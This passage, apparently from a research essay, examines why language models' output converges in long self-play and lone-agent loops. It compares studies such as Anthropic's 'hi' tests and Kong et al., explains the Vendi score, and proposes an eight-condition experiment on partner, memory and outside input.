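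Another possibility is that the late stages need an addressee. The "hi" tests are more informative on this question because Anthropic studied Mythos Preview's responses at scale. The model spent about seven turns working out what was happening, then invented stories, newsletters or ceremonies and made them more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. One story followed eleven animals on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the model's replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

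The person in these tests never thanked or praised the model, so a model's replies can shrink to emoji even when its partner doesn't return its warmth. It may be enough that messages keep arriving and each one needs an answer. But Korpman's monologues turned spiritual without an addressee, so not everything that happens in self-play requires one. The need for an addressee explains goodbyes and emoji better than it explains mysticism.

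Szeider's agents also had to keep going, because the software restarted them as soon as they finished. But each restart came with a template for reflection and planning, which gave them more to do than a bare "hi". This supports the third explanation, that notes and tools keep the content concrete. In Anthropic's self-play conversations, the small tasks that instances invented faded within a few turns, whereas the o3 agent kept its ant-colony project for ten cycles. The models differ, but Opus 4.1 on its own also found new material in nearly every cycle.

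Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4 showed that a model can still reach bliss when it has a task, but tasks may make it rarer. The best current account combines the last two explanations, that repeated demands for a reply produce the shrinking messages and that a written plan gives the agent something else to write about. Nobody has tested either factor separately in a notes loop.

### The studies measured different things

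The word-overlap measure that Strix used misses ideas repeated in new words, and the six-phase scale of Lopez-Sola and colleagues misses any ending that isn't on the way to bliss. An agent that kept expressing gratitude in new words would therefore look settled only on the six-phase scale, while one that kept repeating a spreadsheet formula would look settled only on the word-overlap measure.

When runs are sorted by hand, their categories depend on who sorts them. Szeider put one Gemini run among the philosophical ones, but another reader might have called it a project, because the agent turned its insights into what it called a "Generative Hypertext Engine". One Sonnet run that used creative writing to test whether skills transfer could also have fit either of two categories.

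The Vendi score estimates how many really different texts a collection contains. It can detect repeated ideas if the similarities it uses measure meaning. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), where doubling the number of distinct groups doubles the score.

Suppose an agent has written four notes, two expressing gratitude in different words and two reporting a blocked funnel. The notes in each pair have a similarity of 0.9 in meaning, and notes from different pairs have a similarity of 0. After division by the number of notes, the table of similarities has the eigenvalues 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. The formula given earlier for the Vendi score then yields

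V = exp(−2 × 0.475 ln 0.475 − 2 × 0.025 ln 0.025) ≈ 2.4

The agent wrote four notes, but they amounted to only a little more than two distinct ones. If similarity were measured by shared words and the notes shared none, the score would be 4.

The Vendi score depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If thirty unrelated texts all have a similarity of 0.3 to one another because they share a language and style, they score about 18 instead of 30. Comparisons therefore need the same number of texts, the same text length and the same method of measuring meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that the Vendi score and the average similarity should agree when they come from the same similarity table, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

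To compare self-play with lone runs, researchers could cut all the output into blocks of equal length and record the following:

- **Variety within a run:** the Vendi score of the run's last ten blocks.
- **Variety between runs:** the Vendi score of the final blocks from runs with different openings.
- **Movement:** the difference in meaning between neighbouring blocks, which shows whether a run is still changing.
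- **Late-stage signs:** separate counts of thanks, goodbyes, emoji and empty replies, and the average length of a reply.
- **Subject:** labels from two judges built on different models, who may answer "none of these" and don't see who is speaking.

The first two measures distinguish collapse from an attractor. Ten runs that each repeat a different line score 1 within each run and up to 10 between runs. If all ten repeat the same line, they score 1 on both. The judges may still guess the setting from phrases such as "thank you for sharing that", so researchers would also need to check whether removing those phrases changes the labels.

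### One instance compared with three

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran part of the comparison in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. In their standard set-up, three instances of a model talked without a topic or task for up to 1,000 rounds. Each instance's context contained the recent conversation and older exchanges retrieved from its own memory.

Shorter tests of 200 rounds each made one change, either running a single instance instead of three, removing the long-term memory, or inserting random text every 30 rounds. These changes resemble the three differences that matter here, which are the presence of a partner, the amount of history and outside input. None reliably made the content more varied.

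Kong and colleagues measured how far the meaning of each ten-round stretch had moved from the first ten rounds. The distance grew early and then levelled off, both with one instance and with three. This is the most direct evidence that a model's output can stabilise without a partner.

However, a text's distance from its start can level off while the text keeps changing. This would happen if the text jumped to a new random subject every round. Kong and colleagues partly address this by also measuring the distance between neighbouring stretches, and that distance stayed low.

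Their runs also seem to have been narrow from the beginning. On a version of the Vendi score where 1 means all the texts are unrelated, variety fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs. The gap between the models and human discussions on Reddit was 0.313, about fifteen times as large. The ratio is rough because the texts were divided differently for the two figures, but most of the variety was probably missing from the start. The late rounds also stayed close in meaning to the first ten, whereas Opus 4's conversations moved from greetings to mysticism.

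The groups kept using new words for similar ideas, while the lone instance varied little in either words or meaning. A measure based on word overlap, like Strix's, would therefore make a lone agent look more collapsed than a conversation with an equally narrow range of ideas.

Each condition had only three runs per model, so a sizeable effect could easily have gone undetected. The distances also don't show what a run was about. A lone instance that ended up writing about gratitude could produce the same curve as one that ended up writing about spreadsheets.

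### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would vary three things in every combination, which makes eight conditions, or cells:

- **Partner:** a copy of the model, or the agent's own notes.
- **Memory:** the full history, or a note of at most 150 words.
- **Outside input:** a new fact or small task each session, or nothing.

The least obvious combination is a copy with a short note. One instance writes a message of up to 150 words, and the software clears everything else. The next instance is told the message comes from another AI and replies to it. In the matching own-notes condition, the next instance is told that a text of the same length is its own file. The two conditions differ mainly in whether the text is presented as coming from someone who expects an answer.

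All eight cells should use the same model, the same openings and the same amount of writing. Nachkov and colleagues found that an agent's choice of task was very sensitive to its prompt, so the instructions should differ only where the design requires it. The full-history cells will give the model more to read, so researchers could add neutral text to some of the short notes to check whether length alone matters. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a similar control for DeepSeek, replacing a conversation with 59 turns of Wikipedia prose.

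With 50 runs in a cell, half of which reach a given ending, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such cells, the margin is about 20 points. The experiment could detect the difference between 20% and 60%, but not reliably the difference between 40% and 50%. If an ending never appeared in 50 runs, its true rate would probably be below 6%.

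Fifty different openings, each used once in every cell, would be better than five openings each used ten times. Runs with the same opening tend to resemble each other, so each repeat adds less information. Some openings should be unrelated to AI, such as the arithmetic problem that kept DeepSeek from reaching bliss.

The full design needs 400 runs per model. Opus 4.1 is a natural first choice because it already has results in both settings. A second model should have publicly downloadable weights, because companies withdraw the models they host. Lopez-Sola and colleagues couldn't finish their tests of Qwen3 235B because the hosted version disappeared in October 2026.

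Recording the measures after every 1,000 words would also show when each run changed. The results would bear on the explanations as follows:

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Lone agents reach the same endings as pairs, but after more text or more sessions | The existing lone runs were too short |
| Thanks, emoji and silence appear only with a copy, whatever the memory | These stages need an addressee |
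| Outside input removes the endings both with a copy and with notes | Concrete content prevents them |
| Full history leads to convergence and short notes don't, with or without a copy | The amount of old text in view matters most |
| Lone agents settle reliably, but on something different from pairs | Each setting has its own attractor |

Sentences in the short-note cells could become either more or less varied. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that both can happen in loops that pass on only the latest text. Finding less convergence in those cells therefore wouldn't by itself show that a partner matters.

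Researchers could also test whether a lone agent stays in a state that it didn't reach by itself. They could give it a note from the end of a bliss conversation as its first file and see whether the mystical theme lasts for ten or a hundred sessions. If the theme fades, the agent may need a partner or a longer history to sustain it. If it lasts, the lone agent's difficulty is in reaching the state.

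An experiment in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such a handover can work. The experiment swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents in a simulated world but left their assigned personas unchanged. Over the next 24 hours, each agent behaved like the one whose past it had received. One of the two had fallen silent before the swap, and the agent that received its past became inactive too. Because the memory and the full history were swapped together, we don't know whether a short note would have been enough.
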